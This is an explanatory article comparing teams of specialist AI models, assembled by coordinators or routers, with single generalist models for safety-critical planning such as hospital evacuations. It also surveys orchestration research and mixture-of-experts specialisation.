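# Teams of specialist AI models and single generalist models for safety-critical planning

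## What are specialist teams, generalist models and safety-critical plans?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions that achieve a goal and putting them in a workable order. Developers now often give this task to large language models, which can read a plain-language description of a situation and write a plan for it.

A developer can set up safety-critical planning in two broad ways. One is to use a generalist, a single broadly trained model that makes the entire plan, with or without tools such as a route finder. The other is to choose several specialists from a library, a stored set of models and agents with a description of what each can do. (An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it acts, sees the result and acts again.) Each specialist works on one part of the task and sends a short report to a coordinator, which combines the reports into one plan. It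 is not obvious which arrangement is better when a bad plan can injure people.

### Plans and hard constraints

A plan lists actions, fixes their order and assigns resources to each, within constraints such as time and capacity. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formal definition. The world starts in some state, and each action is possible only in certain states and leads to a new one. A plan is executable if every action is possible when its turn comes, and valid if it is executable and ends in a state that meets the goal. A task is solvable if at least one valid plan exists.

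A hard constraint is a condition that a plan may never break, whatever else it achieves. Objectives such as speed or cost only rank the plans that are left. Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) apply this rule in *BANGLAPLAN*, a benchmark of 1,000 planning problems written in Bangla. They start with all the plans that satisfy every hard constraint, keep those that do best on the first objective, then keep the best of those on the second, and so on. If no plan satisfies every hard constraint, the correct answer is "infeasible".

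In a hypothetical case, a hospital must move 12 patients within three hours. It has four ambulances, and each can move one patient per one-hour round trip, so the fleet can make 12 trips, with none to spare. Four patients need a ventilator, and only two ambulances carry one.

Suppose a team of specialist models plans a patient evacuation. A clinical specialist reports that four patients need ventilators and should leave first. A fleet specialist reports that four ambulances are available, so the coordinator puts all four patients in the first wave. Both reports are true, but the plan is impossible because two of the patients would have to travel without a ventilator. The fleet records showed that the ambulances had only two ventilators between them, but the coordinator never received that information.

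The feasible plan puts two ventilated patients in each of the first two waves:

| Wave | Two ambulances with a ventilator | Two ambulances without |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 2 ventilated patients | 2 other patients |
| Second hour | 2 ventilated patients | 2 other patients |
| Third hour | 2 other patients | 2 other patients |

The three waves must carry four ventilated patients in total, with at most two in each. Six combinations satisfy this, and 2-2-0 gets these patients out soonest. If one of the two ventilators breaks, its ambulance can still carry other patients, but the limit falls to one ventilated patient per wave. The three waves then have room for only three of the four ventilated patients, so no valid plan exists. A good planner reports this and requests another vehicle.

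### What makes a plan safety-critical

NASA's *SWE-205*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, defines as safety-critical anything that "could cause or lead to severe injury, major damage, or mission failure" if done badly or left uncorrected. Software is safety-critical if it contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage afterwards, or detects a dangerous state and responds to it. NASA also tells its engineers to check whether software processes or displays data that people use for safety-critical decisions. On that reading, a model that only drafts an evacuation plan for a duty manager to approve still counts as safety-critical.

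The average success rate is a poor measure for plans of this kind because it ignores how bad the failures are. Two planners could each succeed in 99 evacuations out of 100 but fail differently in the last. One returns no plan, and the staff fall back on their paper procedure, while the other sends a ventilated patient off in the wrong ambulance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of agent benchmarks generally, since a formatting error and a deleted database count equally against accuracy. The paper adopts the practice, used in aviation and nuclear engineering, of assessing how often a system fails separately from how bad the failure is.

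Their own safety score is

1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation),

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Even this can hide what matters. A planner with minor violations in 4% of its runs scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does a planner with violations of the gravest kind in 1% of its runs. Rabanser and colleagues seem well aware of the problem. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average and treat it as a hard constraint, on the grounds that rare catastrophes should not disappear into a mean.

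Three other measures are more useful. The violation rate is the share of plans that break at least one hard constraint. If violations are independent, a 1% rate means the chance of at least one in 100 plans is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The worst case is the most severe outcome across many runs, including repeated runs of the same task, since a model can succeed on one run and fail on another with identical input. Pass^k measures consistency by counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt has about a 59% chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts.

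The remaining measure is correct refusal, which requires measuring both how often a planner recognises that no safe plan exists and how often it wrongly gives up on a task that has one. In BANGLAPLAN, a program that answers "infeasible" to everything scores 25.6%, which beats seven of the eleven model configurations that Masud and colleagues tested. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, found the same trade-off in mechanics problems. Three recent models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. In a later test of four models, Yang and Wang offered "flawed" as an answer and asked for an explanation of the defect. Three models then rejected significantly more of the flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

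The BANGLAPLAN results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a single model that had the whole problem in its prompt, show how much the choice of measure matters. It scored 98.7% on tasks that included evacuation, triage and ambulance dispatch. Of its 13 misses, six were refusals of solvable problems, three failed only on a tie-break rule, and one cost slightly more than necessary. The other three broke a hard constraint; one of them scheduled an ultrasound 40 minutes after a blood test when the rule required 45. The error rate was therefore 1.3%, and the rate of hard-constraint violations was 0.3%. By contrast, in a sample of 50 wrong plans from the small model Qwen3.5-2B, 49 broke a hard constraint.

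GPT-6.1 Sol also flagged 99.6% of the infeasible problems. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap is not a reliable measure of progress, but it is no longer safe to say that language models in general cannot tell when a plan is impossible.

In all these problems, the prompt states every constraint. Results get worse when something is missing. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a diagnostic test of single agents, models likewise handled explicit conflicts between constraints far better than missing information. The coordinator in the hospital case has the harder task, because nothing in the two reports conflicts.

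Dangers that nobody spells out are even harder for models to avoid. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave single models robot tasks such as putting down a knife with a child nearby, and left each model to infer what could go wrong. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. A benchmark that checked only whether the robot reached its goal would have given it a nearly perfect score. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) calls completing a task by breaking a rule "unsafe success". The models that Zhang and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the exact rates have probably changed since.

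### Four ways to specialise

People use "specialist" for several quite different things. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent as a language model, a set of tools, a memory and a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. A developer can specialise an agent by changing any of the following:

- Its trained weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets. A hospital might train a model further on records of patient transfers.
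- Its tools. One agent can query a live traffic service and the others cannot.
- Its instructions. A developer tells one copy of a general model to act as the fleet manager and another to act as the senior nurse. If the copies differ in nothing else, they are role-only specialists.
- Its private information. One agent can read the fleet records and its teammates can't.

A role-only specialist has no knowledge or skill that its teammates lack. If a team of them beats a single copy, the gain must come from something else, such as more computation or narrower attention to each part. The copies are also likely to share blind spots. NASA warns of a similar problem with redundant flight computers, which can all fail in the same way for the same reason if they run the same software.

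The fleet specialist in the hospital case is useful because it can see the vehicle records, but a generalist with access to those records might do just as well. A test in which only the team can read them therefore measures access rather than specialisation. Sometimes access is restricted in practice, for legal reasons or because the records are too large for one model to read at once. A fair comparison then has to keep the restriction in place for both sides.

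### The designs to compare

Five designs come up repeatedly, and their names invite confusion.

- A generalist with tools is one model working in one loop. Kim and colleagues count it as a single agent even when it calls tools or reviews its own work, because all the reasoning happens in one place.
- An assembled team consists of specialists that someone, or some program, has chosen for one task. Team assembly also covers dividing the work and fixing who reports to whom. A commercial example is Perplexity Computer, which, according to IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough*, splits a job into pieces and sends them to specialised agents that work at the same time.
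- A mixture-of-experts model is one neural network in which a learned router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many internal sub-networks. Despite the name, its "experts" do not write reports to a coordinator.
- A modular pipeline is a fixed chain of separately built components with defined interfaces. In a self-driving car, one component might detect pedestrians, the next predict where they will walk and the last choose the car's path.
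- A team with critics or verifiers adds a check on the plan. A critic is a model that looks for faults and can itself be wrong. A verifier is a program that tests the plan against formally stated constraints.

A verifier can catch the hospital's problem only if somebody has written down the relevant facts for it. If its formal description of the fleet also lists "four ambulances" with no information about ventilators, the verifier will pass the impossible plan. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that translating ordinary language into formal terms is itself a source of errors.

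### The case for each side

The argument for teams starts with specialists' expertise. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a scheme called Expert Orchestration, compares a generalist model to a family doctor made to perform brain surgery. It also argues that specialists are easier to get right because a narrow domain needs fewer test cases, has clearer right answers and lets human experts concentrate on what they know. Improving one specialist leaves the others unchanged, whereas retraining a generalist to fix one fault can cause new ones elsewhere.

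A team of specialists is attractive for a hospital because engineers could test the fleet specialist against every vehicle record long before an emergency, and replace it when the fleet changes. The specialists' reports also give investigators a record to examine. Niranjan Balasubramanian of Stony Brook University told IBM that dividing roles between agents helps developers find and analyse failures. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University added that an agent's performance drops as its input grows, which is a reason not to give one model all the information.

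The argument for the generalist is that a single agent keeps what Kim and colleagues call a "unified memory stream", in which each step of reasoning can draw on everything before it. A team has to compress that context into messages, and Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss a "coordination tax". This loss matters for safety because hard constraints often combine facts from different specialties. The ventilator rule, for example, connects a patient's condition to a vehicle's equipment. If one specialist handles patients and another handles the fleet, the fleet specialist cannot tell that ventilators are worth mentioning unless it knows something about the patients.

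The same argument also covers responsibility. If a generalist plans the evacuation badly, investigators know where to look, because one agent had the facts and made the decision. In the team, both specialists reported truthfully and the coordinator made a sensible plan from what it had, so each component could pass its own test even if the plan fails.

Defenders of teams can fairly reply that the fleet report was badly designed, and that a form with a field for equipment would have prevented the error. But a form only covers the constraints its designer foresaw, and emergencies often produce others. The generalist's advantage is also conditional, because the model may overlook the ventilator fact in a very long input.

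The surgeon analogy only works if the specialist is better at its part than the generalist, which still has to be shown. *Beyond Monoliths* is a position paper, and most of its authors work at one company, Martian. Judging by the BANGLAPLAN scores, specialists can add very little to the best single model on small problems where the prompt contains every fact. The case for a team is much stronger in a real evacuation, where records are incomplete and some are in systems that no single model may be allowed to read.

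## How is a team of specialists assembled for one task?

Team assembly begins with a request in ordinary language. Existing systems differ mostly in how they match the parts of the task to models.

### The steps

For the hospital that has to move 12 patients, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. Describe the library. Each specialist gets an entry that records what it can do, how well it has done it, what input it needs and how to run it.
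2. Split the task. The coordinator breaks "move 12 patients within three hours" into parts, such as ranking patients by urgency, listing usable vehicles and finding open roads.
3. Match each part to a specialist.
4. Decide who sees what. The fleet specialist may work alone, or it may first read the clinical specialist's list of patients on ventilators.
5. Run the specialists, at the same time where no part depends on another.
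6. Combine their reports into one plan.
7. Replace any member that fails. If the route specialist stops responding, the coordinator needs a substitute, which may be the generalist.

The impossible evacuation plan described earlier had the right members and failed at step 4.

A coordinator can decide all of this before anything runs, or revise it as results come in. *AgentOrch* (2026) examines workflows that a model writes out in full beforehand, though with software tools rather than specialist models. The model had to pick the right tools and specify how to call each one and how data would pass between them. In one test, all eight models improved when they could see the results of execution and replan. An evacuation team probably also needs to be able to replan, since roads close and vehicles break down.

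### Matching from a catalogue

Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025), in *From an LLM Swarm to a PDDL-empowered Hive*, built a system called Hive around a structured catalogue of models, the Capability Knowledge Graph. The catalogue links each model to the tasks it can perform and records details such as its size, languages and scores on standard tests. Vyas and colleagues filled it from a public index of test results and from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on the Hugging Face website. They also stored a short piece of code for running each model.

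When Hive receives a request, a language model rewrites it as a clear instruction and picks the actions it requires, such as transcribing a recording. A conventional planning program then puts the actions in a workable order. It uses descriptions written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language for stating what must be true before an action and what becomes true after it. For each action, Hive discards the models that break the user's conditions, such as those on licensing, and ranks the rest by size or recorded scores. If Hive has no code for the chosen model, it substitutes another one listed for the same task. It does not make this substitution when a model runs normally but returns a wrong answer.

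Vyas and colleagues tested Hive on 100 requests that needed one to three tasks each. The library held 15 models trained for specific jobs, such as speech recognition and image generation. None of the work was safety-critical. They compared Hive with two earlier systems: HuggingGPT, in which a language model chooses models from their written descriptions, and ControlLLM, which has one fixed model for each task.

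| System | Chose the right tasks | Right tasks in the right order | Produced the expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 74% | 73% | 62% |
| HuggingGPT | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| ControlLLM | 43% | 43% | 47% |

On requests with three tasks, Hive's output score fell to 46%. That score only measures whether the system performed the expected kind of task, so even an inaccurate transcript would pass. The tests didn't include a generalist, so the results don't show whether a hospital needs a team at all. HuggingGPT produced the expected output from a wrong plan 13 times and Hive never did, so Hive's stated plan was a better record of what it had done.

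Vyas and colleagues also report that Hive respected users' constraints in 100% of cases, but this figure comes from only one request, repeated under three conditions. One condition demanded licences that no available model had. Hive correctly returned nothing, while HuggingGPT went ahead anyway. A catalogue makes hard constraints like this easy to enforce because an ordinary program does the filtering. However, the filter depends on the entries being complete, and developers write model cards for general use rather than for a particular hospital.

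### Judges and a router

In Expert Orchestration, the scheme that Quirke and colleagues propose, measurements take the place of developers' descriptions. A judge is a model that scores other models' answers on one quality, such as factual accuracy or legality. A router uses the scores to send each request to the model most likely to handle it well. (Unlike the router in a mixture-of-experts model, this one chooses between whole models.)

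The router can choose a model before any has answered, by predicting from the request alone which will do best. Another option is to have several models answer and a judge pick the best answer, but this takes more compute. A cascade reduces the compute by running one model at a time and stopping at the first answer that a judge scores above a threshold.

Quirke and colleagues ran no experiment of their own and rely on results from earlier systems. CARROT predicts the cost and quality of each model's answer to a request. On a test set called RouterBench, it scored higher than any single model across the range of costs. FrugalGPT, a cascade, cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. Both results concern choosing a model to answer a question, which is much simpler than building a team to write a joint plan.

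The judge is the weak point, since a cascade's quality depended heavily on it in the RouterBench experiments. A judge that gives higher scores to detailed, confident plans could send an evacuation task to the wrong model every time. Quirke and colleagues list further open problems, including how to combine several judges and how to rate a new model that has little performance data. Rating is even harder for large emergencies, because there are few past cases on which to score any model. Combining judges is also risky, because if the router averages their scores, a high score for speed can offset a broken hard constraint.

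### Trained coordinators

A coordinator can also learn from experience which models to use. Much of the most detailed work comes from Sakana AI, a company in Japan. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 7 billion weights to manage much larger ones. For each problem, the Conductor lists the subtasks, the worker for each subtask, and the earlier answers that each worker may read. In one programming example, it assigns one model to devise an algorithm and another to turn it into code.

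Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. An attempt scored 0 if a program could not read the Conductor's lists, 0.5 if the workflow ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. The training used 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning. This method requires many problems with checkable answers, which a hospital could probably get only from simulated evacuations.

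The workers were general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose strengths differ because different companies trained them. None was a narrow specialist. Nielsen and colleagues compared the Conductor with each worker alone, with each worker revising its own answer up to five times, and with four other ways of coordinating the same pool (MASRouter, Mixture-of-Agents, RouterDC and Smoothie). The Conductor beat them all, but its lead over the best single worker depended a great deal on how much reasoning the models could do:

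| Test | Restricted budgets: Conductor / best worker | Maximum budgets: Conductor / best worker |
|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 66.7 / 46.7 | 93.3 / 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 81.3 / 75.3 | 87.5 / 84.8 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 37.8 / 35.8 | 37.9 / 37.5 |

On the mathematics test, the team's lead shrank from 20 points to 2.5, which is less than one question in a 30-question exam. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since there is little room to improve above 90%. But the smaller lead also suggests that a single model can do some of the team's extra thinking if it has the budget.

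A coordinator also needs to split the task well and write clear subtasks. Nielsen and colleagues trained a version of the Conductor with 3 billion weights, and it learned to pick the same workers as the larger version. The larger version still scored higher on coding problems, which Nielsen's team attributes to better-written subtasks. Splitting the task can be too hard for a small model. In early trials for *SciOrch* (2026), which coordinates 16 commercial models on scientific questions, a coordinator with 4 billion weights failed to produce valid splits, so the researchers switched to one with 8 billion.

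The best choice of worker also changes with the task. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a coordinator that could call a cheap, weak model or an expensive, strong one. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. A coordinator that a hospital tuned on easy written questions might therefore choose models poorly for planning.

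Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) covers two later coordinators. The simpler one, Fugu, picks a single worker for each input. To train it, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on each question and averaged the scores. The average score r of worker j then set the probability with which Fugu should choose that worker:

p(j) = exp(r_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(r_k / τ)

The smaller τ is, the more of the probability goes to the best worker. Sakana AI then tuned Fugu further on long coding sessions, because some models that reason well were unreliable at editing files and operating tools. The other coordinator, Fugu-Ultra, writes workflows of up to five steps, as the Conductor does.

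On 11 tests of coding, science, document reading and customer service, Fugu-Ultra beat the best of its three named workers on seven, tied on one and lost on three. The single-pick Fugu won seven and lost four. Fugu's worst loss was on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repair, where it scored 59.0 and Claude Opus 4.8, a model it could have called every time, scored 69.2.

These comparisons are demanding because the best worker was a different model on different tests. But most of the workers' scores came from the companies that sell them, which may have tested under other conditions, and this weakens the comparisons. Sakana AI ran one experiment with identical settings, in which each system tried to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error measure of 0.9774, and the best single model with 0.9781. This gap is smaller than the variation between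 repeated runs of either system, so the experiment doesn't show a reliable advantage for Fugu-Ultra.

Two other projects are closer to specialist planning. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) tests coordinators on formal planning problems, and a plan succeeds only if a validator program accepts it. Every coordinator chose from the same 21 agents, so differences in the results came from the coordinator alone. A trained coordinator with 8 billion weights cost about a forty-fifth as much per task as GPT-5-mini in the same role. *Maestro* (2026) draws on five models, some of which were trained as specialists, such as the medical model MedGemma and the chart reader Chart-R1.

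### Who sees what, and who steps in

When agents in Fugu-Ultra could see each other's work, they tended to follow whichever agent acted first, a problem Sakana AI calls "orchestration collapse". To prevent this, Sakana AI lets an agent see a teammate's work only if the coordinator has listed it for that agent to read. When agents were completely isolated, they repeated each other's tool calls and rediscovered the same facts, so Sakana AI lets them see the tool calls from earlier rounds of the same conversation.

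Both problems would matter in an evacuation. A second clinical opinion is more useful if the specialist giving it hasn't seen the first. But the fleet specialist needs information about the ventilated patients, and under this design it receives that information only if the coordinator identifies this need beforehand.

The design also has to allow for replacing specialists. Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor extra training in which it could use only a random subset of the workers for each question. It then worked well even when only the weaker open models were available. Another version could look at the result of its first workflow and write a new one. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, this version shifted work to Claude and Gemini, and the score rose from 37.8 to 40.0 with less than twice as many calls.

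### How accurate selection has to be

A team only pays off if the coordinator picks the right specialist often enough. Suppose the right specialist succeeds with probability s, a wrong one with probability w and the generalist with probability g. If the coordinator picks correctly with probability p, the team's success rate is

p × s + (1 − p) × w.

This is higher than g when

p > (g − w) / (s − w),

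provided that s is greater than w. With s = 0.90, w = 0.40 and g = 0.80, the threshold is 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. A coordinator that is right 90% of the time gives a success rate of 85%, and one that is right 70% of the time gives 75%, which is worse than having no team.

The threshold rises as generalists improve. If g rises to 0.85, selection has to be right 90% of the time. If the specialist is no better than the generalist, even perfect selection can't make the team better than the generalist. Fugu had this problem on SWE-Bench Pro, where the generalist it had to beat was also the strongest model in its pool. Picking any other model could only help on the problems where that model happened to be better.

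The threshold is lower when a wrong choice does less harm. If w is 0.70 and the other values stay the same, 50% is enough. A developer can get some of this benefit by adding the generalist to the library and instructing the coordinator to use it whenever the match is doubtful.

Choosing the right specialists is harder for plans with several parts. Suppose a plan needs three specialists, and one or more bad choices reduce its chance of success to w. If the choices are independent, each has to be right about 93% of the time for all three to be right 80% of the time. The formula also leaves out any loss from combining the specialists' reports, so the real threshold is likely to be higher.

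For safety-critical work, the same calculation should be done with violation rates. If the right specialist breaks a hard constraint in 1% of plans, the generalist in 2% and a wrong specialist in 20%, the team is safer only if the coordinator picks the right specialist more than (20 − 2) / (20 − 1), or about 95%, of the time. A team whose coordinator is right 90% of the time would break hard constraints in 2.9% of plans. With the success rates above, that team would succeed more often than the generalist but also break hard constraints more often.

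### Can an agent tell when a specialist is worse?

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested how well a single agent finds and operates published specialist models, which were neural networks trained on scientific data. The agent had to read their documentation, prepare the input and write the code to run them. The specialist was far better than the agent's own language model at three of the four tasks: estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images, recognising a type of DNA region, and predicting how RNA folds. The fourth task was 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. The specialist, AstroSage-8B, scored 67.1%, while the language model alone scored 96.7%, so the agent should have answered the questions itself.

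Wiedmann and colleagues varied five things: the information the agent received (four levels), how it reasoned (three), how firmly they prompted it to check its work (four), its time limit (three) and the size of its language model (three). That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations per task. They ran each one five times, for 2,160 runs per task and 8,640 in the main experiment.

The information given to the agents had the largest effect. It ranged from no help, through the specialist's name and instructions for calling it, to a full recipe for the task. On the three tasks where the specialist was stronger, moving between the worst and best levels of information changed the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical variation between repeated runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size. Better information also made runs cheaper and faster, and made the agents' estimates of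 their own scores more accurate. With Claude Sonnet 5, however, the time limit had a larger effect than information, so the ranking doesn't hold for every model.

Picking the right specialist was much easier than using it properly. The agents ran the correct one in 95% to 99% of runs on these three tasks, though the library held only two or four models. On the galaxy task, every completed run with the full recipe matched the specialist's published-method score. With less information, 66% to 92% of completed runs failed to do clearly better than always guessing the average. Agents with no extra information did even worse when they had more time. In the break-even formula, p must therefore be the probability that the coordinator both picks the right specialist and operates it correctly.

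Repeated runs of the same configuration often gave different results. Wiedmann and colleagues found that, among runs that clearly beat a trivial guess on the three tasks with a stronger specialist, differences between repeated runs accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. Across all completed runs, the share was about 61%. A hospital that tested a coordinator once, even in a realistic exercise, would learn little about how it would perform the next time.

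The astronomy result is the most worrying for team assembly. The agents used the weaker specialist in 99.8% of runs, even though they had been told in the prompt that the available models "may or may not be relevant". Their average accuracy was 68.5%, close to the specialist's score and 28 points below the language model's accuracy alone. Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, with 67.9%.

Asking the agents to check their work had little effect on any task, and in about three quarters of runs they checked only the format of the answer. Wiedmann and colleagues also gave two of the models a tool that scored their current answers against the correct ones. The tool helped on every task, but accuracy on the astronomy questions rose only from 70.7% to 72.5% for one model and from 67.7% to 72.1% for the other.

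Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may assume a specialist is better, or may never try answering the questions themselves. They tested neither explanation, and the result comes from one task with one weak specialist. Still, giving agents the full recipe for running AstroSage lowered accuracy from about 71% to 62%. None of the four information levels included the score of the agent's own language model on the same questions. A library entry could easily include that score, which would at least let a coordinator compare the two models.

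## Does a mixture-of-experts model already contain a team of specialists?

Like a team of specialist models, a mixture-of-experts model has a router and a set of "experts", but its experts rarely specialise in anything that matches a job in a hospital. A hospital that buys a single large model of this kind is therefore unlikely to get separate clinical and fleet specialists inside it.

### How the router works

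A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each list separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single one.

For a token x, the router computes a score s_i(x) for each expert i and converts the scores into probabilities:

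g_i(x) = exp(s_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x))

Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run. The layer adds up their outputs E_i(x), each weighted by its probability:

y = Σ_(i in top k) g_i(x) × E_i(x)

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2 and the token is "ventilator". Scores of 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so experts 1 and 2 run and the other two do nothing. If the first number in the output is 4 from expert 1 and −2 from expert 2, the first number in the result is 0.50 × 4 + 0.30 × (−2) = 1.4. (Some models rescale the two weights so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × (−2) = 1.75.)

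The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts. OLMoE, a small open model, has 16 layers and runs 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so a single token uses 16 × 8 = 128 experts, none of which receives a whole task.

Developers use this design because it lets them make a model much larger without needing much more computation for each token. Such models use 2% to 15% of their weights for any one input, according to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026).

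### Why load balancing scatters a subject

Without any correction, a router tends to favour a few experts early in training. Those experts then get more training than the rest, and the router favours them even more. Experts also often run on different chips, so an overloaded one holds up the others. To prevent this, developers usually add a penalty to the training objective:

L = N × Σ_i f_i × P_i

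Here N is the number of experts, f_i is expert i's share of the router's choices and P_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four equally used experts, L = 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router treated every token like "ventilator" in the example, L would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 1.6, and training would push the router to spread tokens more evenly across the experts.

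How much the penalty hurts specialisation depends on which tokens it covers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software computes it separately for each small group of texts that one processor handles. If a group contained only medical text, the penalty would push the router to spread the tokens across all the experts, even if one expert were ideal for medicine.

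Qiu's team instead computed the penalty over the whole training batch, which holds hundreds of texts on many subjects. No expert's selection frequency rose above 0.15 on code or mathematics with the small-group penalty, but many exceeded 0.20 on mathematics with the whole-batch penalty. The models also improved, and one with 15 billion weights went from 48.1 to 54.3 on a test of school mathematics. To check whether the larger sample had helped only by giving a steadier estimate, the team also tried a random sample from the whole batch that was no bigger than the original small group. It brought nearly all the benefit, which means that the variety of subjects made the difference. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also found that experts specialise more when developers balance the load over a batch rather than within each text.

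*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) also gives a mathematical account. It splits token i's list of numbers into two parts, x_i = μ + ξ_i, where μ is shared by all the tokens and ξ_i is specific to token i. In the paper's simplified model, a router that nearly minimises the penalty gives μ the same effect on every expert's score, so μ does not affect which experts are chosen. In a batch of purely medical text, μ presumably includes the fact that the text is medical.

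Balance and specialisation can still coexist in principle. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that strongly specialised experts can share the load perfectly. The *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) avoids the conflict by using training text that, unlike ordinary training text, is divided equally among several languages. Assigning one expert to each language would therefore also split the load evenly.

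### What the experts specialise in

In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, found little sign that its experts divided the work by subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect the cause was "sparse upcycling", which means converting an ordinary trained model into a mixture-of-experts. Later studies cover more models and describe specialisation in different ways, but their findings conflict less than their titles suggest.

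Some of the patterns are very narrow. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by how a standard mixture-of-experts model routed them. The groups were things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered across many groups. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) labelled hundreds of experts automatically and found narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

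A single expert may also do several unrelated things. For each expert in one layer of OLMoE and one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. They sorted these features into about 50 topics. Each expert's features covered about 11 topics on average, compared with one for an expert in a single subject and about 17 for random assignment. Lasy and colleagues argue that this bundling is efficient because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

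Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found a "standing committee" of experts in three open models. In the layers they highlight, the same two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight, whatever the subject of the question. When they blocked the committee in one deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correct answers fell from 39% to 3%. They did not block a random group of experts for comparison, so the drop may not be specific to this committee. They also measured routing by default at the last token of each question, which may be similar across subjects in multiple-choice questions.

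Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer the best reconciliation so far in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They examined individual neurons, the smallest computing units of the network, inside the experts. In each of six models, they picked out the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to text from a given domain, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains and about 6% expected by chance.

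So these networks contain something like a medical specialist, but it is spread over experts that also handle other subjects. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held most of the neurons distinctive of a given domain, and the router sent those experts a larger share of that domain's tokens. This explains why only some researchers find subject preferences in the routing.

A hospital can't separate the medical part of a standard mixture-of-experts model from the rest. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the 32 of 128 experts most relevant to each subject, the model's accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points.

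### Experts trained to be separable

EMO, the model that Wang, Bhagia and Min built in response, groups its experts by subject without any subject labels. During training, it averages the router's probabilities over a whole document, picks a pool of experts with the highest averages and restricts every token in the document to that pool. Because a document usually sticks to one subject, experts that handle the same subject end up being used together. The resulting groups of tokens had themes such as health or film reviews, and keeping just a quarter of the experts lowered scores by only about one point. The researchers report that the full model matches a standard one, but it scored slightly lower on four of five sets of tests, so the method may reduce performance a little. Both models are small, using about 1 billion weights per token.

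FlexOlmo is closer to a library, because different organisations, such as healthcare institutions, can train its experts separately on data that they never share (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). Each data owner starts with the same public model and adds one expert to it. The owner trains only the new expert and its row of the router, and the public parts stay frozen. Since every expert was trained alongside the same public model, the owners can then combine their experts in one network. A version without this coordinated training averaged 38.8 on 24 language tasks, none of which involved safety-critical planning.

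With it and some extra router training on public data, the joined model averaged 47.8. Choosing one whole model for each request scored only 40 to 41, although FlexOlmo also does more computation per token because it runs several experts. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data with the same amount of training computation scored 46.3, but it had seen only half the data. With all the data and twice the computation, it reached 51.5, so keeping the data apart still lowers the score.

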